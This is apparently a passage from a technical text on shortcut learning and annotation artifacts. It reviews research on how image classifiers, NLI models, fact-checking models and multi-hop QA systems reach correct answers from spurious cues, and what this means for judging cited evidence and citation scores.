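Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

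The tag is excellent evidence by the measures used for Merlin. It is distinctive to horse pictures, so its precision must be high, and Morgana would rarely find it in a picture of anything else. The tag alone would give a completeness of only about 20%, but the classifier had other cues for the remaining pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found four strategies for "horse": the horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles of a riding course. The car experiment exposed the tag by putting it in a new place, which Morgana cannot do.

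The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", and a boat that hid some of the water counted as evidence against "boat". Its score for boats was still 70.88%, compared with 77.20% for the network, which relied on the outline of the boat.

The network also had a weakness, which came from how the researchers made pictures square. They padded them by repeating the border pixels, which usually produced a strip of plain blue in pictures of aeroplanes. The grouped heatmaps showed that the network used this strip as evidence for "aeroplane", which inspecting individual heatmaps had not revealed. The network's output changed considerably when the researchers padded the pictures differently.

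### How much of the label is in the background

Unlike a tag, which is either present or absent, a background can influence a classifier to varying degrees. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this influence in *Noise or Signal* using ImageNet-9, a nine-class dataset on which Vandenhirtz and Vogt later tested their P2P system. In one version of the dataset, they covered each object with tiles of its own background. Classifiers trained on these images were right about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The background is thus informative about the object, though much less so than the object itself.

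This alone does not establish that ordinary classifiers use the background. To test whether they do, Xiao and colleagues cut out objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one set of pictures, the backgrounds came from other pictures of the object's class, and in the other set they came from a random class. Both sets have the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

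A ResNet-50 trained on a larger version of ImageNet-9 scored 89.9% on images with backgrounds from the right class and 75.6% on images with random backgrounds, a drop of 14.3 percentage points. The same architecture trained on all of ImageNet dropped 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or its larger number of images explained the difference and found no support for either.

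They also ran a worst-case test, searching many backgrounds for each object to find one that made the classifier name the background's class. They found one for 87.5% of the objects.

Training on random backgrounds reduced the problem. A classifier trained this way was right on only 15% of background-only pictures and gained 17.3 points on pictures with random backgrounds, but it did worse on unaltered photographs. A classifier or selector that ignores backgrounds therefore loses accuracy on a test set with the usual ones. This affects how to interpret P2P's 94.42%, because about 31% of the pixels it left visible on ImageNet-9 lay outside the object, and the score does not separate their contribution from the object's.

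### Grey cubes and a few clean pictures

Turan and colleagues directly tested whether training with Morgana removes a spurious correlation. They used CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes in which the class depends on a combination of simple objects, such as a small cube and a small metal sphere. In the training and validation pictures, the class also correlates with another attribute. For example, grey cubes are linked to one class. The test pictures lack this correlation, so the gap between validation and test accuracy measures how much a model relies on it.

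They compared their concept-based system NCV, here with 12 concepts per picture, with a nonlinear classifier that receives all the concepts and has no adversary. They also replaced some of the training and validation pictures with clean ones without the link. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the versions with three and seven classes.

| Share of clean pictures | NCV, 3 classes | No adversary, 3 classes | NCV, 7 classes | No adversary, 7 classes |
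|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.23 | 3.66 | 6.15 | 7.40 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 4.26 | 3.51 | 5.52 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 2.28 | 2.23 | 3.13 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.21 |

Without clean pictures, NCV with three classes got 99.44% right on the validation set and 94.21% on the test set. An auditor who had only the validation set would have seen near-perfect completeness. In the same setting, the classifier without an adversary scored 95.04% on the test set, which contradicts Turan and colleagues' statement that NCV had the highest test accuracy in every setting. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the adversary had no clear effect there.

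With three classes, one per cent of clean data, or 105 pictures, more than halved NCV's gap but did not help the classifier without an adversary. This fits the water example. Morgana can exploit the grey cubes only if some pictures contain them without the usual class, and a few such pictures seem to have a large effect. But the experiment does not establish that this is why the gap shrank, because Turan and colleagues report no soundness scores for it.

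### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures learn from far larger and more varied data than PASCAL VOC, so its spurious correlations are harder to list in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started instead from the 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. From these, GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out 194 errors that a misleading feature seemed to explain, such as answering "rainy" because someone is holding an umbrella in the sunshine.

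For each error, Yang and colleagues generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The question and the correct answer stayed the same, so this is a form of invariance test. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the feature present.

They then tested 15 models. OpenAI's o3 answered 85.48% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50.00% of those about generated pictures with the misleading feature and 29.03% of those about the original pictures. Guessing would give 40.70%. All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original pictures.

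This is partly because the original pictures were selected from ones that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models tend to make similar errors. The results show that several models share such correlations, but a benchmark built from errors cannot show how common they are. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

Warnings and retraining both helped. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.13% to 41.94% when it was prompted to describe possibly misleading features before answering. Yang and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures with misleading features. Its accuracy on correlations it had not trained on rose from 35.20% to 78.40%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. As with the random backgrounds, some of the model's ordinary accuracy had come from the shortcuts.

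Newer work tries to separate accuracy that comes from the object itself from accuracy that comes from its usual surroundings. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) alters images to measure how strongly familiar combinations of objects lead a model to report an object that isn't there. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) isolates the object's contribution by placing cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) still criticized evaluations for often giving one overall score that mixes the two kinds of accuracy.

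### Uninformative for whom?

Carter and colleagues reduced small CIFAR-10 photographs to sets of pixels that, unlike water, tags and grey cubes, a person cannot recognise and question. They started with the full picture and repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence the least, until about 51 of the 1,024 pixels were left. How well these remnants predict the label depends on who or what classifies them. The first three rows of the table are for remnants selected using one ResNet18 network.

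| Recipient of the remnants | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The network that selected them | 94.8% |
| A second ResNet18, trained separately on full pictures | 25.8% |
| Networks of two other designs, trained on full pictures | 29.2% and 27.5% |
| New ResNet18 networks, trained on remnants | 95.0% |
| Four people, with remnants from several networks | 19.2% |

Guessing would give 10%. The remnants are statistically informative, because a new network can learn to use them to predict the labels of pictures it has never seen. They convey very little to people, perhaps only a colour such as the blue of the sky, and little more to a second network of the same design.

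Some of the information may lie in the positions of the chosen pixels, as in L2X's one-pixel code. Carter and colleagues found that remnants from one type of network could train another type equally well, but this does not rule out a code, since the second network could learn it too. In their more helpful control experiment, new networks trained on a *random* 5% of the pixels reached 50 to 54% accuracy. Random positions cannot reveal the class, so even scattered, unselected pixels contain a lot of information. The rest of the accuracy could come from better pixels, from the choice itself, or both.

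Precision can't show whether 51 pixels are good evidence of what a picture contains, because their exact colours almost never recur in another picture. Changing those pixels and holding the rest fixed can't show this either. A picture of a frog is still a picture of a frog if someone alters 51 scattered pixels, or if they alter 51 pixels in the frog's eye. Good evidence can fail this test because the rest of the picture contains more evidence of the same kind.

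On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues found that a network needed on average only about 9% of a picture's pixels to be at least 90% confident, and that these pixels were often near the border. They included bamboo for "giant panda", the plate and the table for "pizza", and the sky for "traffic light", all ordinary spurious correlations with the label. Networks trained and tested on pictures reduced to a tenth of their pixels classified 71.4% of the test pictures correctly, compared with about 77% for a network given full pictures.

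Whether evidence is uninformative therefore depends on who receives it as well as on the dataset. The CIFAR-10 remnants are nearly useless to a person checking the label, however well a network can classify them. But it would be a mistake to require that evidence always look sensible. Carter and colleagues point out that if a network relies on such pixels, a faithful explanation has to display them. A method biased towards recognisable regions could lead users to believe that the network works as intended.

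## Annotation artifacts in natural language inference and fact checking

The water and the source tags were already in the photographs when researchers collected them, but many text datasets consist of sentences that people wrote for the dataset. The writers' habits can create spurious correlations, known as annotation artifacts.

The best-studied cases come from natural language inference (NLI), the task behind SNLI. Each example pairs a premise, which serves as the evidence, with a hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if it contradicts the premise, and *neutral* otherwise. For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One caption was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

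| Label | Content of the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | At least three people are on the dock. |
| Neutral | The woman sells the sticks to support her family. |
| Contradiction | The woman is not accepting money for the sticks. |

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) uses this example to illustrate three habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. They wrote entailments by making the caption vaguer, for example by replacing a woman and two men with "people". They wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a detail that the caption leaves open. For contradictions, they often inserted a negation or chose an activity, such as sleeping, that rules out almost anything else a person might be doing.

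The instructions may have encouraged this. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned "animals outdoors", puppies running "to catch a stick" and pets "sitting on a couch". "Outdoors" and "animal" later turned out to be among the words most typical of entailments.

Some single words in a hypothesis predict its label with high precision. An uninformative word would have a precision of about 33%, because the three labels are equally common. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, counted words in a part of SNLI with 133,629 training pairs. "Nobody" occurred 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions, and "sleeping" occurred 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. "Humans" occurred 128 times, 95% of them in entailments. Hypothesis length is also a cue, since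 the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues did the same with a neural network that year in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Both groups also used MNLI, a later dataset with premises from several genres, such as fiction and telephone speech. Its "matched" examples come from the same genres as the training data, and its "mismatched" examples come from other genres.

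| Dataset | Always the most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and the hypothesis-only network did better than always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains over this baseline were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses were written by people. But generating hypotheses automatically did not always prevent artifacts. On SPR, which a program had built from templates, the network scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published system with access to both sentences.

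Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that receive both sentences also exploit these cues. They split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. The best of three models that received both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MNLI, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests this, but the easy pairs may also be easier for a model that does compare the sentences, and 72.7% is still about twice what guessing would achieve.

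Deleting the easy pairs does not fix the dataset. Removing every contradiction whose hypothesis contains the word "no", for example, makes that word a cue for the neutral and entailment labels instead.

### What the caption contributes

Suppose a system is given a caption about a man playing the guitar and a hypothesis about a sleeping man. It labels the hypothesis "contradiction" and presents the caption as its evidence. The label is right, and the caption does contradict the hypothesis. But the system may have relied only on the word "sleeping", in which case it would have given the same label for a caption about a man in bed. Then premise 1 of the inference from a high score to supporting evidence would be false, because the system didn't reach the answer from the evidence.

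Premise 2, that each piece of evidence is informative, fails for a more benign reason. Workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption, so every caption appears equally often with all three labels and has a precision of 1/3 for each. The caption is uninformative on its own, although a careful reader needs it. The artifacts reduce how much the caption adds for someone who already knows the hypothesis, which is the quantity that matters.

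A system that highlights words from either sentence fails differently. If it highlights "Nobody" and answers "contradiction", it may have used the word, and the word is informative in the dataset, so premises 1 and 2 can both hold. Premise 3 fails because whether "nobody" contradicts a caption depends on the caption. Morgana would hardly expose this failure because she has few pairs with another label to use. Only about 41 of the 592 occurrences of "Nobody" are outside contradictions.

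### The word-overlap test

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect cues that depend on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. If the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis with complete overlap is therefore entailed about 96% of the time (8.8/(8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 0.96).

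McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned this cue as a rule, in one of three versions:

- *Lexical overlap:* a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- *Subsequence:* a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words.
- *Constituent:* a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, generating 1,000 pairs from each. For every rule, five templates produce pairs that the rule labels correctly and five produce pairs that it labels incorrectly. The only labels are "entailment" and "non-entailment", so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The results below are for BERT, a language model that they had trained further on MNLI. The counts for lexical overlap include those for the two narrower rules.

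| Rule | Pair on which the rule fails | MNLI training pairs for / against the rule | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

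BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, but on HANS it nearly always answered "entailment", so its average over the six results was about 55%, close to chance. Three older models got between 1% and 11% right on examples where the rules fail. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on both labels. Three linguists averaged 97%.

In these cases the model does use the premise, since it has to compare the two sentences to notice the overlap. Removing the premise would change its answers, so the model would pass a test that only checks whether the evidence affects the answer. Overlap is also informative in MNLI, where 2,158 of the 2,419 relevant pairs follow the rule, a precision of 0.89. But shared words cannot show who paid whom, so the failure is again in premise 3.

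McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size. BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score hardly changed (from 84.1% to 84.4%). This makes the training data a more likely cause than the model's design. The repair was partly superficial, though. When they withheld the passive sentences that *do* entail their hypotheses from the added data, BERT got none of these right, probably because the remaining passive examples of this kind were all non-entailments, which introduced a new artifact.

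### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a radical position on which of these correlations are spurious. They argue that in a language-understanding task, *every* correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. A competency problem is a task in which no single feature x_i reveals anything about the label y. With k labels,

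p(y | x_i) = 1/k.

Their reason is that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but it can also be negated or used sarcastically, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

They model the writers' bias as a process of rejection. Imagine someone who draws examples from an ideal, balanced set with two labels. Whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, the person discards the review with probability r and draws again. Of the examples with the word, positive ones then have weight 1/2 and negative ones (1 − r)/2, so the share of positive ones is

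(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

This probability is 0.5 without bias, 0.67 at r = 0.5 and 0.91 at r = 0.9. Gardner and colleagues consider the model a reasonable approximation of the outcome, though they do not think people literally work this way. The formula does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias unchanged. Adding writers helps only to the extent that their habits differ, and they won't differ if everyone has seen the same sample answers.

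The test for artifacts asks whether a word's precision is further from 1/k than chance would explain. If a word occurs n times and has precision p̂ for some label, then for SNLI's three labels

z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n).

Gardner and colleagues allowed a total error probability of 0.01 across all 28,000 words in SNLI, which requires a z-score of roughly 5. A word that occurs 100 times then counts as an artifact if its precision is above about 57%, and the threshold falls to about 36% for a word that occurs 10,000 times. The test therefore flags many frequent words that correlate only weakly with a label, including "for" and "to" for neutral hypotheses and "there" for entailments.

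Such weak correlations seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. The 50 words with the highest z for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the 50 words with the lowest z. The researchers caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and that a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

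Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words is not enough. In their example, a training set of four phrases labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so single words are balanced. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and will then misclassify "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing the word pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but it would also leave nothing to learn, since the pairs determine the label here. In general, a dataset balanced for all word combinations up to the length of its longest text contains no information about the label.

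They also doubt that balance is desirable. People use default assumptions to interpret incomplete statements, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model without such defaults would understand language less well, even though each default is sometimes wrong. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews. Their condition is best understood as a requirement for tests of language understanding, not as a definition of bad evidence.

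In a dataset that met this condition, no single word would be informative, so systems that highlight evidence would have to show combinations of words. A selector that showed only one word per text could succeed only by using a code.

### Claims that give away the verdict

In fact checking, the evidence is a passage from a source and the answer is a verdict on a claim. FEVER, a widely used dataset, contains claims about facts in Wikipedia, each labeled "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". Annotators wrote many of the false claims by altering true ones, often by negating them.

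In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims without any evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, about eight points behind a leading system that used the evidence. Always choosing one label gave 33.3%. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 88% of the occurrences of "failed to" were in refuted claims.

BERT was also trained on Wikipedia, so some of its accuracy may have come from facts it learned there. To estimate this effect, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only network twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. The accuracies were 57.3% and 54.1%, so background knowledge of this kind explains little of the result. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a similar claim-only accuracy of 61.5% for a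 stronger model, which reached 88.9% with the evidence. Evidence therefore improves accuracy on FEVER considerably, even though most verdicts can be predicted without it.

Schuster and colleagues then built a *symmetric test set* in which the claim alone is useless. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state a contrary fact, and combined them in all four ways:

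| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: he is English | supports | refutes |
| Claim: he is American | refutes | supports |

The set has 956 claim-evidence pairs, made from 239 originals. Every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with each verdict, so the precision of any word in the claim or the evidence is exactly 0.5, and a classifier that ignores the evidence gets half of the pairs right. For single words, the set is therefore also a competency problem.

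BERT's accuracy was 86.2% on FEVER's ordinary "supports" and "refutes" examples but 58.3% on the symmetric set. The accuracy of two other models fell from 81.8% to 58.7% and from 80.8% to 55.9%. Some of the drop could come from the artificial facts, since a model that learned in training that Tim Roth is English may give the wrong verdict when a passage calls him American. The pairs were clear to human readers, as two people who labelled a sample of them agreed with the intended verdicts in 94% of cases.

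To weaken the cues, Schuster and colleagues gave more weight in training to examples that contradict those cues, such as supported claims with "did not". This raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set to 61.6% and lowered it on the ordinary examples to 84.6%. Later methods did only somewhat better. The best method compared in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) scored 66.25% on the symmetric set. Anyone choosing among these systems by their ordinary FEVER scores would usually have picked the one that relied more on the wording of the claim.

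### Explanations attached to such data

The e-SNLI dataset adds explanations to SNLI pairs. For each pair, people marked the words they considered important for the label and wrote a sentence justifying the label. DeYoung and colleagues included e-SNLI and a version of FEVER in the ERASER benchmark, so artifacts in the underlying pairs affect how to interpret ERASER scores on these two datasets.

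Consider the caption "A man is playing a guitar" and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping". An annotator would probably highlight "playing" and "sleeping", and write that a man cannot play the guitar while he sleeps. This correctly explains why the label is "contradiction", but not how a model arrived at it. A model that has learned to associate "sleeping" with contradiction, whatever the caption, will also highlight "sleeping". It then matches half of the human highlights, because the word is both a genuine reason for the label and an artifact. Overlap with human highlights therefore cannot show whether the model used the caption. Changing the caption to "A man is lying in bed with his eyes closed" could, because the correct label would no longer be "contradiction", but a model relying on "sleeping" alone would still predict it.

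Explanations written by people or models can also leak the label through their form. "He cannot do both at the same time" fits a contradiction and almost no other label. It passes a check in which a classifier predicts the label from the explanation alone, even though it mentions nothing from the caption or the hypothesis. As with the sea and sky code, the writer knew the label first and chose a form to match. A model trained to imitate such explanations can guess any label from the hypothesis and then produce a sentence that fits it.

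When a dataset contains annotation artifacts, a correct explanation can show a reader why the label is right, but it is weak evidence that the model used the premise.

### When language models write the examples

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of crowd workers to write datasets. Proebsting and Poliak had three models write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions, using a slightly adapted version of the original SNLI instructions. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone.

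| Writer of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Labels that Proebsting and Poliak agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama-2 70B | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, but its hypotheses also revealed the most about the labels. Both are possible because a stock phrase can be correct every time it is used. For a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote that they were "swimming in a pool", a phrase it used in more than 10,000 contradictions. The word "swimming" occurs 16,281 times in its training hypotheses, 92% of them in contradictions, so roughly a third of its contradictions mention swimming.

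Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, also trained classifiers that could use only a few words. With ten words, the classifiers for all three model-written datasets exceeded 60% accuracy, while the one for SNLI was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

Some artifacts in the model-written hypotheses also appear in those written by crowd workers. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than the 72% it scored on SNLI itself. The models did not simply copy SNLI, since their hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same caption. Some give-away words came from the sample answers in the prompt, and the crowd workers may have picked up theirs the same way. The three models are now old, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately did not filter the output, so the figures are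 weak evidence about carefully curated data from 2026. They do show that a dataset with correct labels can still contain artifacts.

### Do current models still use the cues?

Models of 2026 usually answer NLI questions without special training on SNLI or MNLI, so they have less opportunity to learn the crowd workers' habits. On the other hand, they may have seen the datasets on the web. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on pairs from which they had removed all the nouns. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that remained:

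R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

OLMo 3 32B, an open model, normally scored 89.3% on MNLI. With the nouns removed, it scored about 72.5%, keeping 70% of its above-chance accuracy (R = 70), even though a person often could not make sense of the sentences. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models, it kept only 19%. The seven models that answer directly kept 36 to 70% on MNLI and 14 to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 examples per task.

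ANLI has weaker cues than MNLI. A simple hypothesis-only classifier scored 54.3% on MNLI and 42 to 43% on ANLI. But memorization could also explain the difference between the datasets, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo's public training data for copies of the test sentences. Models did not perform better on pairs whose premise appeared there.

They then created new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and some under instructions to avoid its known cues. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and only pairs with undisputed labels stayed in the set. If memory explained the results on MNLI, the advantage should disappear on new pairs in the same style. The table gives the range of R across the models.

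| Words removed | MNLI style (168 pairs) | Without cues (148 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without cues when the nouns were missing. The reverse was true for every model tested when the function words, which include "not", "no" and "never", were missing, as one would expect if the models use such words when little else is left. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because most pairs were checked by only one volunteer each, and the pairs without cues also had longer hypotheses.

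With the sentences intact, the same models scored 93 to 98% on the pairs without cues. They can therefore draw these inferences without artifacts, so their ability to exploit a cue does not show that they need it. A high MNLI score cannot distinguish models that need cues from models that can merely exploit them. Most of the models accessed through a provider also showed no reliable advantage on MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve, except on the new pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave the reason open.

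### Inference models as judges of citations

The same models also produce verification scores. When an NLI model checks whether a cited passage supports a statement, the passage is the premise and the statement is the hypothesis. Any cue that makes the model predict "entailment" too often raises the citation score, regardless of how the system being scored reached its answer.

Word overlap is the most worrying cue because a judge that relies on it would favour copying. Suppose a system makes 100 statements, and the cited passages support 70 of them. Of the other 30, 20 reuse the passage's words but change the relation, as in "The doctor paid the actor", and 10 have little in common with the passage. BERT's average error rate on the HANS pairs where the rules fail is 88%. A judge that wrongly accepts 88% of the 20 statements but is right about everything else will accept about 70 + 18 = 88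 statements, giving a citation recall of 88% instead of 70%. A system that made as many errors in its own words would get 70%.

In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, planting a few words of the answer in an irrelevant passage was sometimes enough to make a model cite it. If the same words mislead the judge, it will approve the citation, and the score will not reflect the error it was meant to detect.

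Negation could distort the score in the other direction. A judge trained on FEVER may have learned that claims with "did not" are usually refuted, and would then reject negative statements that the source supports.

Agreement with human annotators on an ordinary sample is only limited evidence that a judge is reliable. BERT scored 84% on MNLI even though it failed almost completely on pairs that break the overlap rules, because such pairs are rare in MNLI. If only two of 100 sampled citations were of this kind, a judge could get both wrong and still agree with people 98% of the time. A better check would pair each statement with its source and with a version of the source edited to mean the opposite, as in the symmetric test set.

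Little research has measured how much these artifacts distort citation scores in practice, and the closest evidence comes from inference tasks. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) found that language models often wrongly answered "yes" to some fairly simple problems, and suggests word overlap as a possible cause. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found that even with random premises, models answered "entailment" more often when they took the hypothesis to be true from their training. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this bias resembles the hypothesis-only effect but comes instead from what the model learned before it saw an inference dataset. Balancing the words in such a dataset would therefore not remove this bias from a judge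 model.

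## Questions that can be answered without the cited evidence

A system can sometimes answer a question without the evidence it cites. Another part of the input may reveal the answer, or the model may have learned it in training. The system can then cite a correct source for an answer it would have given anyway.

When a question can be answered without the cited evidence, that evidence can still be good enough for premises 2 and 3 to hold, as with the document on Germany's capital. But premise 1, that the system reached the answer from the evidence, may be false. This differs from a spurious correlation, such as water in pictures of boats, where the evidence itself is poor.

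How much the evidence E adds depends on what the system has without it. If Q is the rest of the input and Y the answer, the contribution of E is

I(Y; E | Q) = H(Y | Q) − H(Y | Q, E),

the uncertainty that remains given Q alone, minus the uncertainty that remains given both. For a trained model, the first term also depends on what it remembers. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions about capitals from memory and all 100 when it has documents, and cites the right document each time. Accuracy and citation recall are both 100%, but only 10 answers needed a document. A model that remembered only 20 capitals would get the same two scores and need the documents for 80 answers.

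A model may still have used evidence it did not need. The first model could have read the document in all 100 cases, and the two scores are not enough to tell whether it did.

### One paragraph instead of two

*HotpotQA* (2018) introduced a dataset of questions meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In its standard version, a system receives those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. It has to return the answer and the sentences that support it, and is scored on both.

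One question concerns the former name of the animal that the Lomako reserve in the Congo protects. The intended solution has two steps:

1. The paragraph on the reserve reveals that the animal is the bonobo.
2. The paragraph on the bonobo gives its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee".

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) points out that only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can skip the first step and just look for an animal with a former name.

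To find out how often one paragraph is enough to answer a question, Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately and takes the answer from the most promising one, so it cannot combine paragraphs. Its answer F1 was 67.08. The best system in their comparison scored 69.76, though on a different part of the data.

People can take the same shortcut. On 200 "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph leads to the other, graduate students scored 87.37 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 when one of the two relevant paragraphs was missing. Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand:

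- 27 really required both paragraphs.
- 35 were easy because the irrelevant paragraphs contained no plausible alternative, as with the bonobo.
- 26 contained a redundant condition. One described the founder of a company as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder.
- 8 needed only one fact to begin with, and 4 had faulty annotations.

Questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first, were harder to answer from only one paragraph. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on the comparison questions that needed both paragraphs.

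Harder irrelevant paragraphs were only a partial remedy. When Min and colleagues chose ones that misled their model, its F1 fell to 46.84, but retraining on similar examples brought it back to 60.10. The original model still scored 53.12 when given 500 retrieved paragraphs plus the two relevant ones. Whether a question needs a piece of evidence therefore depends on both the question's wording and the other material supplied.

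### Supporting facts without a connection

A system can pass without connecting the paragraphs even if it must return the supporting facts as well as the answer. It can find the reserve paragraph by matching the name "Lomako", and the bonobo paragraph because it is the only one about an animal. It then returns the right answer and the right evidence without using the first paragraph to choose the second. If someone edited the reserve paragraph to name a different animal, this system would still answer "pygmy chimpanzee".

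In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) test for what they call *disconnected reasoning*, in which a model answers a question without connecting its supporting facts. For a question with supporting facts f₁ and f₂ in a context C, they run the model once on C without f₁ and once on C without f₂. They keep the more confident answer and pool the supporting facts the model identified in each run. If the combined output is correct, the model did not have to connect the facts, because it never had both at once.

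For the bonobo question, the test might go as follows:

| Paragraph removed | Answer | Confidence | Supporting paragraph found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | pygmy chimpanzee | 0.9 | bonobo |
| Bonobo | a wrong name | 0.2 | reserve |

The more confident answer is right and the pooled evidence is complete, so the system passes both checks by disconnected reasoning.

XLNet, a large language model at the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues attribute only 17.5 points of this to connecting facts, about as much as for a much simpler model. When they trained XLNet on the split contexts, it had an F1 of 59.8 for the answer and 91.2 for identifying the supporting paragraphs. Without connecting the facts, it was therefore even easier to score highly on the evidence than on the answer.

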